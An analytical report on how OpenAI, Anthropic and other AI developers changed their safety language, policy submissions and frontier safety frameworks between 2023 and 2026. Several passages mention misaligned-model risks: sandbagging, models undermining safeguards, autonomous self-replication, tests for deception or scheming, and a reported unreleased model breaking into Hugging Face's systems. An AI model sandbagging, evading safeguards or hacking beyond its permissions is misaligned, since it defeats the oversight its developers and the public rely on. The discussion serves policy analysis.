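OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of the state rules it wanted relief from. The California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models write and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. Its official title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, combined the language of safety, security and innovation. OpenAI described it as a regulation focused on "frontier model security", although most people on both sides had argued about it as a safety bill. But OpenAI had already opposed the bill in August 2024, before the administration it was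 now addressing took office.

Google also wanted protection from liability. It wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took this to mean that Google would escape blame if somebody used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google argued that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it, and that a developer often can't see what a customer does with a model. That is reasonable when a bank uses a chatbot badly, but less convincing for the pathogen, because the developer is the one who can test for that ability and block it before release. Ten months earlier, in Seoul, Google had promised to hold back any model if it could not contain the model's severe risks, including misuse.

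#### Exports, copyright and China

All of the companies that wrote about export controls appealed to national security or to competition with China, and they wanted quite different things:

- Anthropic wanted tighter controls. It asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company could still sell to China, to lower the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy without a licence, and to limit exports of certain model weights.
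- OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in the export rule that the Biden administration had issued in January. But it wanted more countries in the top tier, and no caps there on computing power.
- Google feared that the same rule would burden American cloud companies and prove "counterproductive".
- Meta opposed any export controls on open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. It told the administration that such controls would take the US out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard.

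So "national security" predicts very little about what a company wanted. It does somewhat better at predicting whom the company was writing to.

OpenAI even presented copyright as a security issue. It wanted the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works under fair use, and warned that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to claim that America would lose because its companies had to pay for data, and pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was well known. No one had treated copyright as a safety issue before, so OpenAI was adding security language to an ordinary commercial argument rather than replacing safety language.

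Meta was already using some of this language under Biden. In March 2024, Meta (2024) told a Commerce Department agency that open source was "the foundation of U.S. innovation and global technological leadership". A year later it told OSTP almost the same thing, that open source AI was "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership". The earlier text also mentions national security, but it adds a claim that openness leads to "better, safer products". If Platformer's count is correct, the 2025 text doesn't mention "safety" at all, though it would take a side-by-side comparison of the two texts to conclude much from that.

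Microsoft wrote more about trust than the other companies did. *The People Have Spoken* (2025), a study of the submissions by the Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, quotes its view that wide adoption depends on "trust in how technology itself performs". Microsoft wanted proper funding for NIST, whose measurements and standards it thought would help adoption. It also urged defence and intelligence agencies to use American models, which they could run on the classified cloud services Microsoft sells.

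#### What happened to loss of control

These submissions roughly fit the expected pattern, in which companies that move to security language still discuss biological and cyber risks but say less about misalignment. OpenAI and Google both mentioned cyber risks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but neither discussed misalignment. OpenAI used the word "aligned" only to describe countries aligned with democratic values or with the Chinese Communist Party.

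Anthropic came closest to raising the risk of losing control of AI models. At the end of a list of measures against theft, it asked for a study of security requirements that might be needed to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act on their own for long periods. Officials who knew the field would recognise the worry, but others would probably read the request as another line about hackers. Amodei had written about the risk openly in his Paris statement less than four weeks earlier. Anthropic's beliefs had probably not changed much in that time, but its audience had changed from the general public to an administration that had made its dislike of the subject plain.

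### Sorting the submissions by content

Carvão and colleagues tried to sort the submissions by what people wanted. They read 45 closely, 16 of them from large technology companies and the others from smaller firms, investors, trade associations, other businesses, universities and advocacy groups. They also gave all 10,068 published comments to a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which assigned each one up to two of six worldviews:

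- accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness, transparency and accountability
- open AI innovators, who favour open models and shared data
- safety advocates, who put long-term and catastrophic risks first
- public interest AI, for people concerned with rights, inclusion and who benefits
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset

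The researchers told the model not to rely solely on key phrases, and to consider why a writer had used a word such as "risk". But they also supplied typical phrases for each worldview, including "AI safety" for safety advocates, so vocabulary must still have influenced its classifications. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. In an earlier trial, its worldview classifications matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about 85 per cent of the time. This measures consistency more than accuracy, because two models can misread a text in the same way.

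Carvão and colleagues found advocacy for safety "largely absent" among the companies, with Anthropic as the notable exception. They grouped OpenAI and Meta with the accelerationists, and found Microsoft and IBM more concerned with trust and documentation.

The company that the Harvard researchers singled out for its advocacy of safety had therefore not used the word except in names. Platformer's count suggests that all the companies had gone quiet together. The Harvard reading suggests that one of them was still asking for much the same things under another heading. Platformer's own columnist saw this too. He compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with AI risk as the pill and national security as the peanut butter. (He also disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

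The Harvard reading also has problems, and they all make Anthropic look more like a safety advocate than its submission does. The researchers defined safety advocates by their concern with catastrophic risk and alignment, but neither term appears in Anthropic's submission. Their evidence was mostly about government testing and protecting AI laboratories from theft. Intel also qualified by that standard, because it had recommended security features in computer hardware. The researchers wrote that Anthropic argued for "binding regulation", though elsewhere they quoted its conditional sentence about required testing. They also quoted Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but the wording in the text Anthropic posted is that theft could "significantly harm" it.

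Anthropic's reputation may also have affected how its submission was classified. The researchers let the language model use file names to identify who had written each comment, and they obviously knew who Anthropic was when they read its submission themselves. Someone who knows the company's history will read a paragraph as being about safety when they would take the same paragraph from Lockheed Martin as ordinary defence lobbying. It would have been fairer to remove the names and ask readers to sort the texts again.

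Still, the reading is more accurate than the count. Anthropic differed from OpenAI and Google on whether a developer may refuse a test, which is a real difference in policy. Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic chose its words for the occasion. When the administration published the finished plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised it for "strengthening safety testing" and said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission. In March, Anthropic had called the same kind of work national security evaluation.

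Other people were still talking about safety. After the discards, 9,318 comments came from what Carvão and colleagues called civil society, a broad group that included private individuals, universities and non-technology businesses. Its main concerns were safety, harm, civil liberties and copyright. Some 463 of these comments contained little detailed policy but much hostility to generative AI, and some of the writers wanted development to stop. Civil society commenters were responding to the same notice from the same administration as the companies, but had fewer contracts and export licences to hope for.

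### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Altman first testified in May 2023 to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing about rules for AI. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He submitted a written statement each time.

| Word | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 31 | 0 |
| "regulation" or "regulations" | 4 | 0 |
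| "risk" or "risks" | 10 | 1 |
| "national security" | 1 | 1 |
| "democratic" | 1 | 4 |
| "China" | 0 | 0 |

The later statement is less than a third as long, but at the 2023 rate it would still have contained "safety" perhaps nine times, so length doesn't explain the word's absence. The change of subject partly does. The 2025 hearing was about computing, innovation and winning the AI race, and Altman wrote about data centres, energy and the $500 billion Stargate project.

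Altman moved from safety vocabulary mainly to innovation vocabulary, with some language about national advantage. He wanted an "American-led version of AI" to prevail over an authoritarian one, which had a precedent in his 2023 promise to help the US maintain its leadership. The phrase "national security" appears once in each statement, so it did not replace "safety".

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, used "safety" 31 times, for the protection of children, for reducing false or hateful output, and for OpenAI's general practice. He did not mention extinction, although he signed the one-sentence statement about it in the same month. The nearest he came to loss of control was a remark that outside evaluators had tested whether GPT-4 could "carry out certain autonomous actions". Discussion of catastrophic risk fell less between the two statements than the word count suggests,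 because the 2023 testimony contained little of it.

The proposals changed more than the tone did. In his 2023 statement, Altman called regulation of AI "essential". He wanted companies to have their most powerful models tested before release, by outside testers as well as their own, and to publish the results. To ensure this, he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", and that countries look into intergovernmental oversight. When senators questioned him, he went further and recommended independent audits, tests for dangerous capabilities such as self-replication, and a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences.

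By contrast, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) contains no proposal for regulation. In his spoken answers, Altman said that requiring government approval before companies release AI would be "disastrous".

OpenAI's policy on licensing had changed since 2023. In March 2025 it told OSTP, in writing and under no pressure, that cooperation with the government should be purely voluntary and that companies should be free of state rules for frontier models. A licensing requirement would be mandatory, so it conflicts with that position. Altman's testimony is weaker evidence of the change, because he may have meant both of his statements. In 2023 he had only asked the government to "consider" licences for a few extremely capable models, which is narrower than approval for every release, and a friendly question about a heavy approval process invites a strong answer. The different committees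 can explain the choice of subject, but they can't explain the change in OpenAI's policy.

Altman had also grown more confident. In 2023 he wrote that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already deployed "vastly outweigh the risks". In 2025 he predicted that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude" with artificial general intelligence, which did not yet exist but which he expected during Trump's term.

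Three paragraphs of Altman's 2025 statement, about how AI improves with investment and gets cheaper, come almost word for word from OpenAI's March submission. The passage on safety is much shorter. Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe", that new abilities would bring new risks, and that OpenAI therefore tests its models "relentlessly" and leads the industry in transparency. He did not name a model, say how long testing took or identify an evaluator. Two years earlier, he had told senators that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and had named an outside group that evaluated it.

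## OpenAI's mission statement, published writing and Preparedness Framework

In his May 2025 statement to the Senate, Altman also said OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The same wording drew news coverage nine months later because OpenAI had used it in a tax return to replace a longer text that contained the word "safely".

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety rules is harder to summarise than the deletion, but it is better evidence of a change in conduct because it changed what the company had to do before releasing a model.

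### The mission in nine tax returns

American non-profits describe their mission every year on a return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) extracted the wording from OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. He points out that the wording has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

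In its first return, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By the return for 2021, it planned to build the technology itself, and its goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". The word "safely" first appeared in the return for 2022, which described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2023 has the same text. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, has only the short sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

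Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote for Fortune that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. It had been in two of the eight, as the wordings listed in the same article show. But all eight contained "safe" in some form, so Fortune was wrong about the adverb and right about the idea. (The headline is also off by one, since six different wordings make five changes.)

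The 2024 tax return also still uses the word "safely" on the page after the new mission, where OpenAI's account of the year's work mentions the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". OpenAI apparently changed the mission without revising the rest of the form.

#### Was it a retreat?

The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim took the deletion as a sign that OpenAI now put profits ahead of safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). His argument depends on the timing, since OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 to become a more conventional for-profit company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares. The new mission statement also dropped the promise to be "unconstrained" by the need for a financial return.

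The short mission statement, however, is much older than the restructuring. It appears in OpenAI's charter, which TNW's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described as new in April 2018. The charter's web page has no date, so OpenAI could have edited it since, but OpenAI (2019) used the same wording in an announcement dated March 2019, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated it in 2023. For more than seven years, then, the mission OpenAI gave the public was shorter than the one it gave the tax authorities, until it made them match in November 2025. The politics of 2025 can't explain why OpenAI wrote the short statement in 2018. They might explain why OpenAI added it to the tax return when it did, but the restructuring a month earlier is a simpler explanation.

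The older texts don't fully clear OpenAI, though, because they accompanied the short mission with a stated aim of building safe AGI. In the charter, the next sentence promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". In 2019, the mission sentence itself continued "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". In the tax return, OpenAI kept the goal but left out any mention of building safe AGI to achieve it. When OpenAI announced its restructuring, it said that over the years "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", as Gioino reported.

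The omission could matter legally. As Ebrahim describes the restructuring terms, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and the mission no longer mentions safety. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt a release. One can still reasonably read the mission as requiring safety, since an unsafe AGI would hardly benefit all of humanity, but somebody would now have to argue for that reading, which was unnecessary when the text included "safely". The deletion therefore makes OpenAI's boards slightly harder to hold to account, but it is poor evidence that the company had changed its mind about risk.

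In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) kept the short mission and added five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of the five replaces the charter's "Long-term safety" heading, but the text still discusses safety. Altman wrote of "preventing catastrophic harm", technical work on alignment, and periods when OpenAI might have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further".

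The charter promised that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. This was the charter's most unusual promise, and the principles contain no equivalent. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noted that the newer one gives society a role, which is to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

### Counting words in OpenAI's articles

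Wilfley and colleagues counted terms in OpenAI's web articles, which contain far more text than a mission statement. They collected everything they could find in the website's News and Research sections, removed footnotes and acknowledgements, and grouped variants, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" count as one term. They defined 75 such concepts and published yearly figures for nine. They also read by hand the articles that mentioned ethics or had a safety tag. They asked how OpenAI talks about ethics and concluded that it had absorbed ethics into safety. They did not set out to test whether the election changed anything.

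The table gives monthly rates in brackets, counting 2025 as seven months (for "safe", 322 ÷ 7 = 46).

| Term | 2023 (per month) | 2024 (per month) | 2025 to July (per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 384 (32) | 687 (57) | 322 (46) |
| risk | 203 (17) | 386 (32) | 199 (28) |
| alignment | 37 (3.1) | 40 (3.3) | 18 (2.6) |
| governance | 33 (2.8) | 18 (1.5) | 5 (0.7) |
| responsible | 50 (4.2) | 28 (2.3) | 37 (5.3) |

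The rate for "safe" fell by a fifth but stayed well above its 2023 level, the year of the extinction statement. The size of the fall depends on dividing by seven months. If the last articles date from the first days of July, six months is the better divisor, and the rate becomes 54, with almost no fall.

Yearly word totals are not available, so I compare how often terms appear relative to each other, which doesn't require knowing the amount of text. For every 100 uses of "safe", OpenAI used "alignment" 89 times in 2022, 10 times in 2023, and 6 times in both 2024 and 2025. "Governance" fell from 9 in 2023 to 3 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. Most of the decline in both terms relative to "safe" therefore came before the change of administration. The 2025 figures are based on small counts, with only five uses of "governance", so I would not conclude much from them, but they show no sign of a sharp break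 that year.

"Security" is not among the nine terms, but it appears in Wilfley and colleagues' map of topics, where a cluster they call "Security & Adversarial Robustness" sits near safety engineering. The map combines all the years, so it doesn't show change over time. The word also appears in the name of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024. That name is one of the phrases that contributed to the increased use of "safety" in 2023 and 2024. The researchers have released their code, so someone could count uses of "security" by year.

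OpenAI tagged 13 news articles "Safety" in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025, which suggests a rise in 2025. But OpenAI also changes tags after publication. *Planning for AGI and beyond* first had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and now has only "Safety".

### What the Preparedness Framework lost and gained

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the kind of document that 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. It replaced that version with the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, two months after the Paris summit.

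Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower. The 2025 version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

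| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | "catastrophic risk", including existential risk | "severe harm": thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Areas with thresholds | cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; autonomy | cyber; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | required | depends on expected access, for example if OpenAI will release the weights |
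| Tests during training | whenever effective computing power more than doubles | at a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | independent audits of the grades | outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
| Safety drills | at least yearly | "deprioritize[d]" |
| Careless rivals | no provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions |

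OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and dropped existential risk from the definition, although "catastrophic risk" remains in a sentence about the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also added the language of innovation. The 2023 version introduced the biological category only in terms of risks, while the 2025 version mentions "unlocking discoveries and cures" before weapons and opens the other two categories in a similar way.

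The 2025 framework covers misalignment in more detail than the 2023 version, contrary to the expected move away from safety language. The 2023 text does little more than require evidence that a critical-risk model is "sufficiently aligned" not to start dangerous tasks by itself. The 2025 text has an appendix of safeguards against a misaligned model, including monitoring of its actions, limits on its permissions, and tests for "deception or scheming". A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs such safeguards before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A month before publishing this version, OpenAI had sent the White House 15 pages that did not discuss misalignment, so it evidently wrote differently for officials than for engineers.

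The revision was weaker on which abilities trigger a response. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself "in the wild" was a critical risk, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards brought the grade down. In 2025, OpenAI moved this ability to a new list of research categories, which also included sandbagging (doing badly on tests on purpose), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI said it did not yet understand well enough how autonomous replication leads to harm. If it finds the ability in a model, it plans to make the ability a tracked category, so it would write the rule after it already had the model.

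The new self-improvement category also has a gap. A model reaches High in this category if it gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that reaching this level triggers only security controls.

#### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that the problem needs solutions across society and does not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would instead rely on its usage rules and investigations of influence operations. The argument is coherent, since slowly shifting voters' opinions does not cause thousands of deaths. But Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" in persuasion, the highest grade at which the old rules allowed a release.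 If a model had reached the next grade, OpenAI would have had to add safeguards or hold it back.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but said this did not "get OpenAI off the hook". He put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model, whose reply called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category.

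Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a less visible change. He wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow task, and testers do it to learn how much help a determined attacker could get. Adler was still glad to see the update, which nobody had forced OpenAI to make.

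The text mostly supports Adler's claim. The 2025 version still calls for tests that approximate what an attacker could achieve, including tests on a model that almost never refuses, but it mentions fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. "Quietly" is also fair, because the change log describes the new approach to testing as "more detail", and the public summary, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention fine-tuning.

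#### The clause on rivals

OpenAI announced the clause on rivals openly. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

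The reasoning behind the clause is that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, one company's restraint protects few people. That is true of some misuse but less true of misaligned models, because each additional system without proper safeguards adds to the chance of an accident. The last condition is also weak, because a company could meet it with minimal safeguards if the other developer had none.

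OpenAI already takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions. Elsewhere in the framework, it tells its advisory group to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply to formal changes in the requirements, but it is unclear whether they also apply to that judgement.

In its charter, OpenAI had addressed the danger of a race by promising to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead. The 2025 clause concerns a careless rival, so it doesn't strictly contradict the charter, but it allows OpenAI to lower its own standards in response to competition.

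### Days instead of months

Days before OpenAI published the revision, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and they complained of less thorough work and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling this "reckless". The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. All three are American companies, so the pressure the sources described was commercial and had little to do with China or the White House.

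Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change. When Altman told senators in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4, he was including the time spent improving the model as well as testing it. The later figure is the time that testers had with a model. OpenAI had also automated more of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of its models, called "checkpoints", and the company replied that these were nearly identical to the versions it released.

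OpenAI's reply on fine-tuning was less satisfactory. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run its specialised misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning, only on older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly, but its own framework required fine-tuning at the time. If the report is accurate, OpenAI failed to follow its written rule before changing it. The revised framework also made automated tests routine, with slower expert studies as an occasional check on them. OpenAI cited more frequent releases as the reason.

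### The framework and the safety teams in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" and went beyond what the law required.

Three months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety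 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training. It considered the old framework, written largely in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The people responsible for this work had changed repeatedly. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that Jan Leike, the head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with the leadership over safety strategy. Ebrahim cites a Platformer report that OpenAI had also disbanded its "mission alignment" team by early 2026.

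In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied it, telling the news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

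The two accounts differ less than the denial suggests. In both, separate leaders handle separate risks, and the disagreement is mostly about whether that still counts as a team. The three areas OpenAI named are the framework's three tracked categories. The spokesperson did not say who was responsible for the risks of sandbagging or of models undermining their safeguards, but may have left that out because the statement to the reporter was short.

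In the 2023 framework, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for running the evaluations, watching for unknown risks, and sending a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version mentions neither the team nor the monthly report, so if OpenAI did disband the team, it did not violate any rule still in force.

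## Anthropic's deleted commitments, national security arguments and revised scaling policy

Anthropic's words and conduct diverged, while OpenAI's changed more or less together. OpenAI loosened parts of its safety rules in the same spring that it stopped talking about safety in Washington. In 2025, Anthropic removed a set of Biden-era promises from its website and defended risk measures mainly on national security grounds, but it also applied its strictest safeguards yet to a new model. In February 2026, it gave up its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even though it was still writing openly about catastrophe.

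### The missing White House commitments

Anthropic opened a web page in late 2024 to track its voluntary commitments. The page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. The promises included those made to the Biden White House in July 2023.

By 6 March 2025 Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) summarises posts on X about the removal by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors changes to AI companies' policies. The deleted text included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. Separate commitments on AI-generated sexual images remained.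 Anthropic had also renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance". He wrote that the company still followed the White House commitments and was working on a fix. People of Color in Tech understood him to mean that the removal was unintentional, though he doesn't explicitly say so in the words it quotes.

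Anthropic had restored the commitments by 28 August 2025, when they were fourth in a list of eight. Anthropic also keeps an archived copy with the same list. The copy is labelled 19 November 2024 but mentions the company's Economic Index, which only started in February 2025, so it could date from just before the deletion or from after the commitments were restored.

When Anthropic updated the page on 23 July 2026, it matched most of its practices to the pledges they help to fulfil, such as the Seoul commitments and the newer Trusted Tech Alliance. It matched none to the 2023 White House commitments, but it had not matched any to them in the two earlier versions either, so this is not a further retreat.

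The companies had no obvious excuse to drop these promises when Trump took office. They had told the White House they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and Trump created no such regulations by revoking Biden's executive order.

Anthropic had a good record of keeping its commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Anthropic met 80 per cent of the indicators, second only to OpenAI at 83 per cent, while the average was 53 per cent. Only those two companies shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with AISI, and only those two tested for every kind of risk the commitments named. Anthropic was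 also the only company to disclose a programme against insider threats, meaning staff who might steal a model.

The scores stop two months before the deletion, so they can't show whether Anthropic behaved differently afterwards. They also depend on disclosure, and a company that takes down a page could lose points even if its staff carry on as before. Because outsiders have little else to go on, a deletion can matter even when the company's conduct stays the same.

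The deleted promise about bias attracted suspicion because Trump had just ordered agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and NIST removed fairness from its instructions to outside researchers that same month. The three later versions of Anthropic's page give this suspicion little support. All three list "representation and discrimination" among the risks the company studies and describe a "fundamental commitment to safety". By July 2026, Anthropic had added research on "political evenhandedness", which fits the administration's complaints about biased chatbots, but it had kept its research on discriminatory outputs.

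The public evidence doesn't settle whether the deletion was a clumsy edit or an intentional one that Anthropic reversed when somebody noticed. Neither explanation would show that the company stopped doing the work it had committed to.

### Safety measures under a security heading

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic had presented export controls, government testing and biological weapons all as matters of national security. Biological weapons are plainly a concern for both safety and security, and testing is almost as easy to connect to both. Export controls are connected to safety less directly. If China gets fewer advanced chips, American developers have a bigger lead, and a developer with a lead has time to stop and test.

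Anthropic later wrote part of this reasoning into its scaling policy. In the 2026 version, the company promises to delay a dangerous model when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. Under that policy, export controls that hold back Chinese developers make a delay somewhat more likely, though they don't slow OpenAI or Google. They also protect Anthropic's business from Chinese competition, so its support for them doesn't prove that safety was the motive.

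Anthropic returned to the word "safety" that spring when it commented on a draft report by a working group that advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on AI. It complained that not all companies published the tests they ran, and wanted more openness about "safety and security protocols". It cited its White House submission for the forecast that powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026, so it gave both governments the same forecast in different vocabulary. It also used innovation language with California, saying that disclosure could work in a "light-touch way that does not impede innovation".

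Security concerns also entered Anthropic's internal rules. On 31 March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. Until then, public discussion of biological weapons had mostly been about terrorists and lone amateurs. Anthropic was using some of its national security language to decide what safeguards a model needed, which suggests that the language was not only meant to appeal to Washington.

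In February 2026, Anthropic was still appealing to both safety and American leadership. It explained a donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy, as support for policies that would keep "meaningful safeguards" and "sustain America's AI leadership".

### Sacks's charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Clark published an essay in much less diplomatic language. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied in a post on 14 October (Kelley, 2025, Nextgov). He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

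Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written to suit itself. In Paris, Vance had made a similar accusation against large incumbents, without naming Anthropic.

Amodei answered on 21 October with a long post about what he called "inaccurate claims", in which he stressed agreement with the administration. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) lists the company's federal contracts and its public support for Trump's AI Action Plan among his examples. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) adds that he mentioned praising Trump's executive orders on American competitiveness and meeting the president at an energy summit in July. According to Kelley, he also asked for a national regulatory standard and said the company would keep speaking honestly about AI's risks as well as its benefits.

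Most of this does not answer Sacks, because a company can agree with the president about power plants and still exaggerate a danger to get favourable rules. The federal contracts show that Anthropic was useful to the government, but not whether its warnings were true.

Sacks had a reasonable point about interests. Anthropic already published the sort of documents that it wanted other companies to publish, so a transparency law would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. On the other hand, the rule it described to California was mild. In its 2026 policy it also wanted any future regulator to "spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden", which is not what one would expect from a company trying to bury newcomers in paperwork. (It could have written that line with Sacks in mind, of course.)

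Clark's essay is also evidence against the view that Anthropic tuned all its language to please officials, because describing AI as a mysterious creature was unlikely to win favor with the White House. Amodei's answer a week later was closer to the March submission, but the essay shows that the company's public language did not soften uniformly in 2025.

### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic introduced its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Until spring 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons.

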